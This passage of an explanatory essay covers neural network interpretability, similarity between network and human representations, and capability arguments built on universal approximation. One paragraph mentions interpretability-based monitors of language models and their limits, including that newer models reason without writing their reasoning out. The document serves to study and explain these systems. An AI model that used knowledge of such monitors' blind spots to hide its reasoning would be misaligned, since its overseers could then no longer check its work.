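which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2.

With a single circle, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 for a reliable choice. The network uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

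Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network to test whether it uses the waves in its weights or whether they are only a side effect. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the other frequencies slightly improved it. Replacing the output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosine terms, a simplified description of the network, lowered the loss on new pairs from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$.

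They also measured, throughout training, how well the network would do with only the five frequencies and how well without them. Both measures changed steadily during the long period when accuracy on new pairs hardly moved. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the trigonometric method alongside the stored answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped last, when weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step, removed what was left of the memorised answers.

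Both solutions fit the training pairs, so the training procedure must determine which one the network learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one explanation based on weight decay. Memorising takes more weight for each additional example, while the trigonometric method takes the same amount for any number of pairs, so weight decay favours the trigonometric method once there are enough of them. The explanation correctly predicted that a network that had generalised would go back to memorising if training continued on too few examples. It may not cover every case. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without a penalty such as weight decay, but they cite other researchers who argue that grokking can arise from a quirk of the optimiser.

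A decision tree with threshold tests on the two numbers cannot use the trigonometric method. Each leaf gives one answer for a rectangular block of pairs, and any block with more than one pair contains two neighbours whose sums differ by 1. A tree that is right on every pair therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 12,769 pairs, which makes it a lookup table.

Mathematicians can recognise the network's method, but it isn't how people add. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. So a network can learn a compact method that works on new cases but differs from the one people use.

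### Wheels, windows and cars

No comparable formula exists for recognising objects in photographs. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues published a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on more than a million photographs to assign one of a thousand labels. To find out what a hidden unit responds to, they looked for images that activate it strongly, or constructed such images by optimisation. They then followed the strongest weights from one layer to the next.

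Units in the early layers respond to edges and patches of texture, and later ones to curves, then to eyes, wheels or windows. A unit for dog heads receives strong connections from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A unit for cars combines units for windows, car bodies and wheels, arranged roughly as they are on a car. The network also reuses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings. It therefore computes a compositional function of the kind that deep networks can represent with few units, and people have words for its intermediate results.

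The evidence is less complete than for addition because the team traced only selected pathways through the network. They also could not make sense of some units, the best known of which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

For years the leading explanation of such units was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units. For example, two units can store three concepts if each concept activates them in a different proportion, so that the three point in directions 120 degrees apart on a graph of the two units' activity. Measuring activity along one concept's direction gives 1 if that concept is present and −0.5 if one of the others is, and a rectified linear unit turns the −0.5 into zero. When two concepts are present at once, each measures only 0.5, so the scheme works best for concepts that rarely occur together. If networks work like this, researchers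 can learn little from a single unit about which concepts are present and have to separate the mixture first, usually by training a second network.

### Are single units readable after all?

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that superposition was the wrong explanation. He and Olah had found the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which information about cars seemed to spread into unrelated dog units. He now thinks they misread the circuit, because nothing later in the network recovers the car information from that combination. The unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

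Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data. The share of last-layer units that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero in the original to 99–100% in the new version. In Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of units have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately, and about another 7% have two related functions. He thinks many of the remaining puzzles are units whose function expanded in small steps. One unit first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

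He calls this a working hypothesis, and other researchers were cautious. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the strongest models' internal workings. Neel Nanda, who led the addition study, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly.

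More systematic studies followed in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, reports that the hidden units of language models can be described concisely and that few of them matter at a time. In one model, keeping only the most active 7.8% of units in the parts tested raised the loss by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number for each token (a word or piece of a word). The largest model in the Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

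*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each unit adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one unit is activated by a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and by a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but in both cases the unit adds the name John. In the paper's samples, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

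These results make it more likely that the parts of a language model correspond to categories people recognise, but they are not yet descriptions of the algorithms it uses. If 90% of units are readable and a computation depends on ten of them, the chance that all ten are readable is 35%, assuming independence. Even if all ten were readable, someone would still have to work out how they combine, which is the step that made the addition result convincing.

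### Learning as a search for programs

Many interpretability researchers suspect that the addition network and InceptionV1 are examples of a general rule. They hypothesize that deep learning succeeds because it is a practical form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data. A program here means a solution built from small steps, each of which uses only a few earlier results. Every network is trivially built from small steps, so the hypothesis is about training, which is supposed to set the weights so that a general-purpose network becomes a particular program.

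Ray Solomonoff described the ideal version of such a search in the 1960s. His method considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. In the addition task, storing the answers to the 3,830 training pairs takes about 26,000 bits, while a program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder needs a few hundred at most, so the method would overwhelmingly favour the short program. However, no computer can carry it out, because it involves infinitely many programs, including some that never finish running.

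Supporters of the hypothesis also point to less direct evidence. A small network can represent any function that a short calculation can compute, which would explain how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues is also consistent with the hypothesis, since a short program can predict real labels but not random ones. Different networks also tend to learn similar internal representations.

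Most of this evidence supports equally well the weaker claim that networks tend to learn simple functions. The theories of generalisation discussed earlier require only this weaker claim, and they apply however a network computes its function. Only inspection can support the further claim that a network's internal mechanism is like a program, and inspection has produced complete explanations only for small networks on simple tasks.

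Supporters concede two problems of their own. One is that programs are discrete while weights are continuous. Take the two ways of computing $|x|$ and blend them:

$$(1+t)\max\{0,x\}+(1-t)\max\{0,-x\}-t\,x.$$

At $t=0$ this is the sum from the start of this section, and at $t=1$ it is the difference. For every value in between, the network still computes exactly $|x|$. The mechanism changes along the way, but not at any particular value of $t$. A precise version of the hypothesis would need a rule for which weight settings count as the same program. Some researchers hope to derive one from singular learning theory, which studies directions in weight space along which a network's behaviour does not change.

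The other problem is how gradient descent could find a good program. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, strings of 100 bits, so searching through all programs of even that length is hopeless. Gradient descent instead takes small steps that reduce the loss. Perhaps it can reach complex programs gradually by learning simpler ones first. The staircase theorems prove something like this for a narrow class of target functions.

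Those theorems also cast doubt on the idea that training simply favours short programs. Standard networks struggle to learn the parity of a large unknown subset of 100 inputs, yet a program that computes it needs little more than the 100 bits that specify the subset. If training does search for programs, it favours those it can reach through a series of small improvements, which are not necessarily the shortest.

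A more obvious objection is that most large networks look like a mess inside. Supporters reply with a 2017 study in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used neuroscience methods to examine a simulated microprocessor running old video games. For example, they disabled single transistors and checked which games still ran. These methods did not reveal how the chip works, even though it runs programs. Failing to find a program by inspection is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. But supporters can explain any failed inspection this way, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Two experiments from 2025 come closer to testing it.

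### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's entire output. The activity of each hidden unit across all positions also forms a picture, so every intermediate step is visible.

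One network came from Picbreeder, an earlier project in which website visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The networks behind the pictures gained units and connections over the generations. The other network learned by stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull. Both produced the same output, but their internal representations were radically different. The evolved network built the picture from orderly parts, while the trained one had what Kumar and colleagues call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that several disconnected pieces represent a single concept. "Entangled" means that things that should vary separately affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated portrait also alters the leaves in the background.

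Symmetry illustrates the difference. Suppose a network first computes $x^2$, where $x$ is the horizontal distance from the middle, and uses only this value for everything that depends on left and right. Its picture is symmetric and stays symmetric however the later weights change. Another network could produce the same picture by drawing the left and right halves with separate units, but changing one weight would then typically break the symmetry. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention, which was also true of the two formulas for $|x|$.

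Kumar and colleagues found that altering a single weight changed the picture in more meaningful ways in the evolved networks. They expect fracturing to matter most where training data are sparse, because a network that has learned the same principle in several separate pieces may fail to apply it to unfamiliar cases.

The experiment clearly shows that a network can produce the right output without an orderly mechanism, but it is weaker evidence about large models. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and do not claim that all gradient descent leads to fractured networks. The Picbreeder network also differed in more than its search method, because it grew step by step and the skull was never a fixed goal. Gradient descent can produce an orderly mechanism too, as it did in the addition network, at least with weight decay and a task that has a compact solution. It remains an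 open question whether language models are more like the addition network or the fractured skull network.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues looked for a mechanism without opening the network. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits of planets until it predicted the planets' positions well. They then gave it a small amount of further training on a related task, predicting the force on a planet. In Newton's law this force is

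$$F=\frac{G\,m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the star and the planet, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. A network that already used this law to predict positions should learn the new task easily. Instead, its predicted forces were poor. When the team searched for a simple formula that matched them, they got formulas unlike Newton's, and different ones for different samples of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned rules of thumb specific to its original task.

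But predicting a planet's position well doesn't require forces. If the orbit is a circle, the planet's next position can be found by rotating its current one by the same angle as in the previous step. This rule is exact, works for any star and doesn't use masses or an inverse-square law. The calculation is longer for an ellipse, but Johannes Kepler described elliptical orbits decades before Newton explained them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse, but much weaker evidence that it had learned no compact method.

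The result does count against a stronger version of the program-synthesis hypothesis, in which a network recovers the process that generated the data. Many programs fit the same observations, and the one training finds may work on the original task but be useless for another. A physicist would want the law that also covers falling apples, but nothing in the training data rewarded the network for learning it.

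### Reading a large model

A plausible explanation of a network can also be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses of the time found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. If a researcher checks 10,000 units in a network for a match with some concept, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of matching by luck, about ten will match.

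Many interpretability methods can produce convincing explanations of untrained networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state its uncertainty. The addition study does well by this standard because its formula predicted the effect of removing parts of the network. A label based only on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly is much weaker evidence.

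The leading companies no longer make a complete account of a model their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to reach, and that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

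Anthropic's team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that the company already uses, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Such a monitor can be useful without explaining the whole computation, but it gives no assurance about the parts it doesn't cover.

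Simon, Kunin and colleagues propose studying networks at a coarser level. Their "learning mechanics" would predict overall quantities, such as how the error and the size of the weights change during training, without identifying every circuit. They expect this programme and interpretability to help each other. In the addition task, inspection showed that the strength of the five frequencies was the quantity worth measuring. A theory of training would have to predict when the network switches from memorised answers to those frequencies, and how many training examples the switch requires.

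## Comparison with people on categories and similarity

Cognitive scientists often study how people organise objects by showing them three objects and asking for the odd one out. Given a lizard, a fern and a dog, most people would probably pick the fern, because the other two are animals. An image network might pick the dog, because the lizard and the fern are both green. It could still name all three correctly, so its accuracy would not reveal that it groups them differently from people.

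### How to measure likeness

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, derive a network's choice from its representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each image. The similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists. Suppose a network records only two properties:

| Image | Greenness | Animal features |
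|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2 | 1 |
| Fern | 2 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |

The lizard and the fern have a similarity of $2\times2+1\times0=4$, the lizard and the dog 1, and the fern and the dog 0. The lizard and the fern are the closest pair, which leaves the dog as the odd one out. The similarities also give a measure of confidence. The probability of choosing the lizard and the fern as the pair is

$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{1}+e^{0}}\approx0.94.$$

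The odd-one-out score is the share of triplets on which the network and people make the same choice. Guessing gives one third.

This network has the information it needs to answer as people do, but gives it too little weight. If we halve the greenness values and double the animal features, the lizard has a similarity of 4 with the dog and 1 with the fern, so the fern becomes the odd one out.

Another method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compares all the pairwise similarities at once. It ranks the pairs by similarity for the network and for people, then correlates the two rankings. From most to least similar, the network's order is lizard–fern, lizard–dog, fern–dog. If people's order is lizard–dog, lizard–fern, fern–dog, the rank correlation is 0.5, even though the two disagree about the odd one out. Real studies use many more objects, and 100 objects make 4,950 pairs.

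Error agreement compares answers instead of representations. Suppose a person and a network each classify 90% of pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81% of the pictures and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82% by chance. A common score, Cohen's kappa, corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

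It is 1 if the two fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 if their mistakes are unrelated, and −0.11 here if they never fail on the same picture.

### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence that accurate networks use different cues from people comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and four convolutional networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that matched either cue:

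$$B_{\text{shape}}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50, then a standard image network.

Texture was enough to do fairly well on the training task. A modified network that could only detect patterns within patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue to the label. On these pictures, the patch-based network's score was 10%. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81%. Its architecture, and therefore its representational capacity, was unchanged, so the shift from texture to shape came from the training data.

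Later work has weakened the claim that convolutional networks simply prefer texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the mixed pictures have texture all over the background, while people answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of objects. Both features exaggerate the difference between networks and people. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) confirms the background problem, since removing that texture raised the networks' shape bias without retraining.

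Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. When they smoothed away texture, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. So the network with basic training differed from people mainly in how much it depended on local shape, and better training removed most of that difference.

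The shape-bias ratio also does not show how often a model recognises either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a model with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. Their revised test uses separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures. Each picture's score is one divided by the rank of the right label among all the model's labels. If the right label comes first for one picture and fourth for another, the scores are 1 and 0.25, and their average is 0.625.

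On this test, a standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference. Three versions of OpenCLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, and three of DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, all significantly preferred shape. Current vision models therefore look more like people on this point than the networks of 2018 did. But recognising a shape in isolation is different from choosing by shape when texture suggests a different answer. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that it gave the results they expected for different training methods, so it is less independent as evidence.

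*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites findings that models that combine vision and language are more shape-biased than the image networks inside them, and that the wording of the prompt shifts this bias.

### Patterns that people cannot see

People can at least see texture, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use patterns people cannot make sense of. These patterns predict the label well, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them, so the researchers called them non-robust features. Such changes produce adversarial examples, pictures that look normal to people but that a network misclassifies.

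An invented example shows how a pattern can be both useful and invisible. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Suppose each value is on average 0.02 higher than usual in cat pictures and 0.02 lower in dog pictures, but varies independently by about 1 from picture to picture. Nobody could notice a shift of 0.02 in a single value. But the average of all 3,072 values varies by only about 0.018, so whether it is above or below usual gives the right label about 87% of the time. Raising every value in a typical dog picture by 0.04 gives it the average of a typical cat picture.

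To test whether real networks use patterns like this, Ilyas and colleagues changed ordinary pictures imperceptibly so that a trained network assigned each one to a chosen category, then labelled each picture with that category. In one version, they chose the categories at random, so anything a person could see in a picture was unrelated to its label. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified unaltered pictures well. In the invented example, the altered dogs labelled "cat" have the same average as real cats, so a network can learn a rule from them that also works on real cats.

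This is stronger evidence than a network's mistakes would be, because it shows that the invisible patterns help a network give right answers. A network can therefore score well on a test while using cues that no person uses or could check by eye.

The account does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes some that use no predictive pattern in the data and instead exploit quirks in one network's weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the patterns are, arguing that if they were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

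### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are becoming more alike. They proposed that these networks converge on one statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

Their measure uses neighbours. For each of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model. For the picture's caption, they found the ten most similar captions according to a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that match:

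$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{10}.$$

Better language models had higher scores, although the models had been trained only on text. The highest score was about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

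They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to contain the best one, and networks prefer simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Some training methods make the similarity of two items $a$ and $b$ equal, up to a constant, to

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

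where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur close together. If beaches and seagulls each appear in 1% of scenes and together in 0.5%, the ratio is 50, whether we count pictures or words. A vision model and a language model would then learn the same similarities. The proof fails when pictures and text contain different information, and Huh and colleagues mention that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

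### Tests of convergence in 2025 and 2026

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis and links it to human preferences. When people preferred one picture over another for a given caption, the preferred picture's representation aligned more closely with the language model's representation of the caption.

Two studies from 2026 instead found problems in the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, shows that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated representations. Wider networks have more dimensions in which chance matches can arise. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match among them. To correct for this, the team repeatedly shuffled the pairings of pictures and captions and counted only similarity above the level produced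 by shuffling.

After the correction, most of the convergence disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data. On one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but it stayed near 0.85 when alignment was measured by shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

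Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection in which the models search for neighbours. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest are about 1% of the collection, and for a picture of a car they may just be other vehicles. In a collection of millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. With 15 million items, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections. The score between vision and language models was stable only when the number of neighbours stayed at 1% of the collection as it grew.

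This explains why the models still shared neighbours after the correction by Gröger and colleagues, who also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently. Short captions are only part of the reason, because longer captions improved the agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models. Among the recent models, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge tests were no longer associated with closer alignment to vision models in the way the 2024 trend predicted. The trend partly continued for tests that more closely resemble text prediction.

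Language models may also be similar for reasons unrelated to reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they represented their inputs in similar ways but were much less similar in the later processing that leads to an answer. The similarity was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. The paper also compared them with random models and attributed part of the similarity to their shared architecture.

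### Likeness to people is a separate question

Two networks can be very similar to each other without being similar to people. The four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested all chose texture more often than shape. If the similarity rankings of two networks correlate at 0.9 with each other, and one network's rankings correlate at 0.3 with people's, the other network's correlation with people can be anything from −0.15 to 0.69.

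There is some direct evidence that networks resemble people. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that language models arrange colours roughly as human perception does. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* found that networks with various architectures, sizes and training methods could match people's behaviour well. However, its main analyses used the layer of each network that fitted people best, and that layer varied a lot between networks. Picking the best of many layers can raise a score by chance.

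How closely networks resemble people can also depend on the level of processing. *MAME*, which adjusts images in response to people's judgements, found good agreement between people and networks on high-level features but a mismatch in low-level processing. Burgert and colleagues cite work in which even networks that cope well with distorted images made different mistakes from people.

### Retraining vision models on human judgements

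Muttenthaler and colleagues tried directly to make vision models more like people. They started from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people who picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects. The 1,854 objects in the collection form about a billion possible triplets, so the answers cover less than half a percent of them.

They first adjusted an existing vision model by multiplying its representations by a matrix and adding a constant. They chose both to match people's answers and how uncertain those answers were. A penalty kept the adjustment close to a uniform rescaling, so that nearby pictures stayed close to each other. The adjusted model matched people on 61.7% of new triplets, and variation between people limited the possible match to about 66.7%. The team then used the adjusted model to answer ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures and trained other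 vision models to reproduce its answers, which gave those models far more examples than people could have labelled.

The team also collected new human judgements at three levels of detail to test the retrained models. The last column shows how much people agreed with one another.

| Triplets | Original models | Retrained models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
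| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two pictures of one class, one of another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

On broad categories, the worst of the original models was barely better than guessing. One of the original models placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, and retraining moved the lizards towards other animals.

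A model's score can be higher than the rate at which people agree with each other because the test compares the model with the majority answer. If 75% of people pick the fern and 25% pick the dog, two randomly chosen people agree only 62.5% of the time, while a model that always picks the fern scores 100%.

The retrained models were also less certain on triplets that took people longer. On broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

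The new structure often helped with other tasks. When models had to learn each category from one labelled picture, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. It also improved on all four benchmarks where the test pictures showed different subtypes from the training pictures. On photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The human judgements therefore seem to have given the models a useful inductive bias for these tasks. The bias may not help on others, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement has flaws that a technical system may do better without.

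### Categories in language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 language models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They grouped the items by the similarity of the models' representations and measured how well the groups matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layers.

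The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name, and correlated this with people's ratings. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. The highest correlations came from small, older models, with BERT, which Google released in 2018, reaching 0.38. BERT's larger version, with 340 million parameters, matched human categories at least as well as models a hundred times its size.

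So the models group roughly the right items together but mostly don't order them within a category as people do. This resembles the split that Koepke and colleagues found between vision and language. The result concerns the models' internal representations of words, so a model might still answer correctly if asked whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird. The study also excluded closed models, whose representations outsiders can't access.

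Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress categories more efficiently than people, who keep more nuance. They score a grouping by adding the number of bits it preserves about each item to the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group, and lower scores are better. For example, sorting eight items into two groups of four preserves one bit. But the distances come from the models' own representations, and the method that formed the models' groups makes those distances small. Human categories would probably score worse even if people compressed just as efficiently by their own standards of similarity, so I don't put much weight on this conclusion.

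### Where human-like structure comes from

Model size seems to matter least. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that scale and architecture had essentially no effect on how well vision models matched human similarity judgements, while the training data and the objective had a much larger effect. The results for BERT suggest something similar for language. In the tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model trained on both text and images, did only as well as the better vision models or slightly better, and clearly worse than the retrained ones. The evidence that scale makes networks more alike is about their similarity to each other, not to people.

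Changing the training data can greatly change how much a network relies on a specific cue, as the repainted pictures did for shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) also changes the training data, using a sequence of images modelled on human visual development.

Direct human supervision produced the clearest gains in overall similarity judgements. The first step of the retraining multiplied the representations by a matrix, which can only reweight and combine what is already in them, such as the lizard's greenness and animal features. Ordinary training had therefore already supplied much of the information that people use, but had not given it the same importance. This may be why a small sample of human answers could change so much.

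### What a similarity score can miss

Like a benchmark score, a similarity score depends on which items are in the test. If every wolf stands in snow and every dog on grass, a network that compares only backgrounds will still group the pictures by species. Even if a network's representations match people's perfectly, it may use them differently. Suppose a network represents animals and backgrounds exactly as people do, but its last layer uses only the background to choose the label. Its similarity rankings would match people's on any set of pictures, but it would still label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

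Average scores also hide differences between people. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that representations may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, so a model that matches the majority may match some groups much better than others.

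## Arguments about AI that start from universal approximation

People also cite universal approximation in arguments about how capable AI will become and whether it will be safe. Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, made a video with ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. While the universal approximation theorem is on screen, the narrator says that the way developers train AI "draws on fundamental principles of computation", which suggest that a large enough model should be able to do any intellectual task people can do.

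### From any function to any task

Spelled out, the argument in the video has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Doing an intellectual task means producing suitable outputs for given inputs, so every such task corresponds to a function.
2. A large enough network can approximate any function.
3. Therefore a large enough network can do any intellectual task.

In an online discussion, one viewer said that showing the theorem in the video was dishonest, because polynomials and sine waves have the same property and the theorem is irrelevant to how well training generalises. Another agreed that the argument was invalid but suspected honest confusion, and the first viewer withdrew the word "dishonest". Someone who had worked on the video later accepted the criticism and called the scene an honest mistake, although the script's main author still disagreed.

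The argument is flawed because "can" changes meaning. In the second premise it means that suitable weights exist, just as suitable entries exist for a large enough lookup table, but in the conclusion it means that someone could actually obtain a model that does the task.

The argument is stronger if we replace the second premise with the result about circuits described earlier. If a computer can do a task in a moderate number of steps, some network of moderate size can do it too. Brains do intellectual tasks with limited resources, so if their work amounts to a calculation, a network of practical size could do the same work. This is a good answer to the objection that networks are the wrong kind of thing to do intellectual work, but it gives no reason to expect that gradient descent will find the weights. For example, a small network can compute the parity of a subset of its inputs, but standard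 training struggles to learn this function when the subset is unknown.

*A review of the Bio Anchors report* (jylin04, 2022) criticised Ajeya Cotra's attempt to predict when AI will transform the world from the computation that brains and evolution have used. It denied that universal approximation by feedforward networks is positive evidence that deep learning will produce such AI. One reason is that a fixed function of the current input has no memory. If someone types "yes", such a network gives the same reply whatever question the person is answering. Language models avoid this particular problem by taking the whole conversation as input, and jylin04 conceded having no crisp argument that networks with memory would fail.

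jylin04 also pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that both contains one capable of general intelligence and is small enough to search efficiently. This repeats the gap between existence and discovery one level up, with architectures in place of weights. Later progress in AI can weaken the worry, but the evidence then comes from what trained models do, and the theorem adds nothing to it.

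### Can a network learn a changing world?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, from October 2026, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith concede that models can represent a wide range of functions, but deny that anyone can obtain the right one. A model trained on past data comes with a guarantee only if new cases follow the same distribution, and they argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never settle into a fixed distribution because both are non-ergodic. They conclude that no trained model can reach general intelligence.

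A process is ergodic if the average over a long time in one history equals the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 40%. The average over many players grows by 5% a round, because $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so the typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents.

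The gamble shows that an average over many cases can be badly misleading about a single case, but the gamble itself is not hard to learn. Anyone who has watched a few hundred rounds can estimate the two multipliers and predict both the average and the typical result. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems are less regular than this gamble. That may be true of some of them, but it does not follow from non-ergodicity.

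The step from "no guarantee" to "impossible" has a further difficulty. According to Landgrebe and Smith, the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic situations without any preparation. As materialists, they regard the brain as a physical system, and evolution and experience could shape it only through past events. If a brain shaped this way can cope with a changing world, change alone cannot prevent a trained network from coping.

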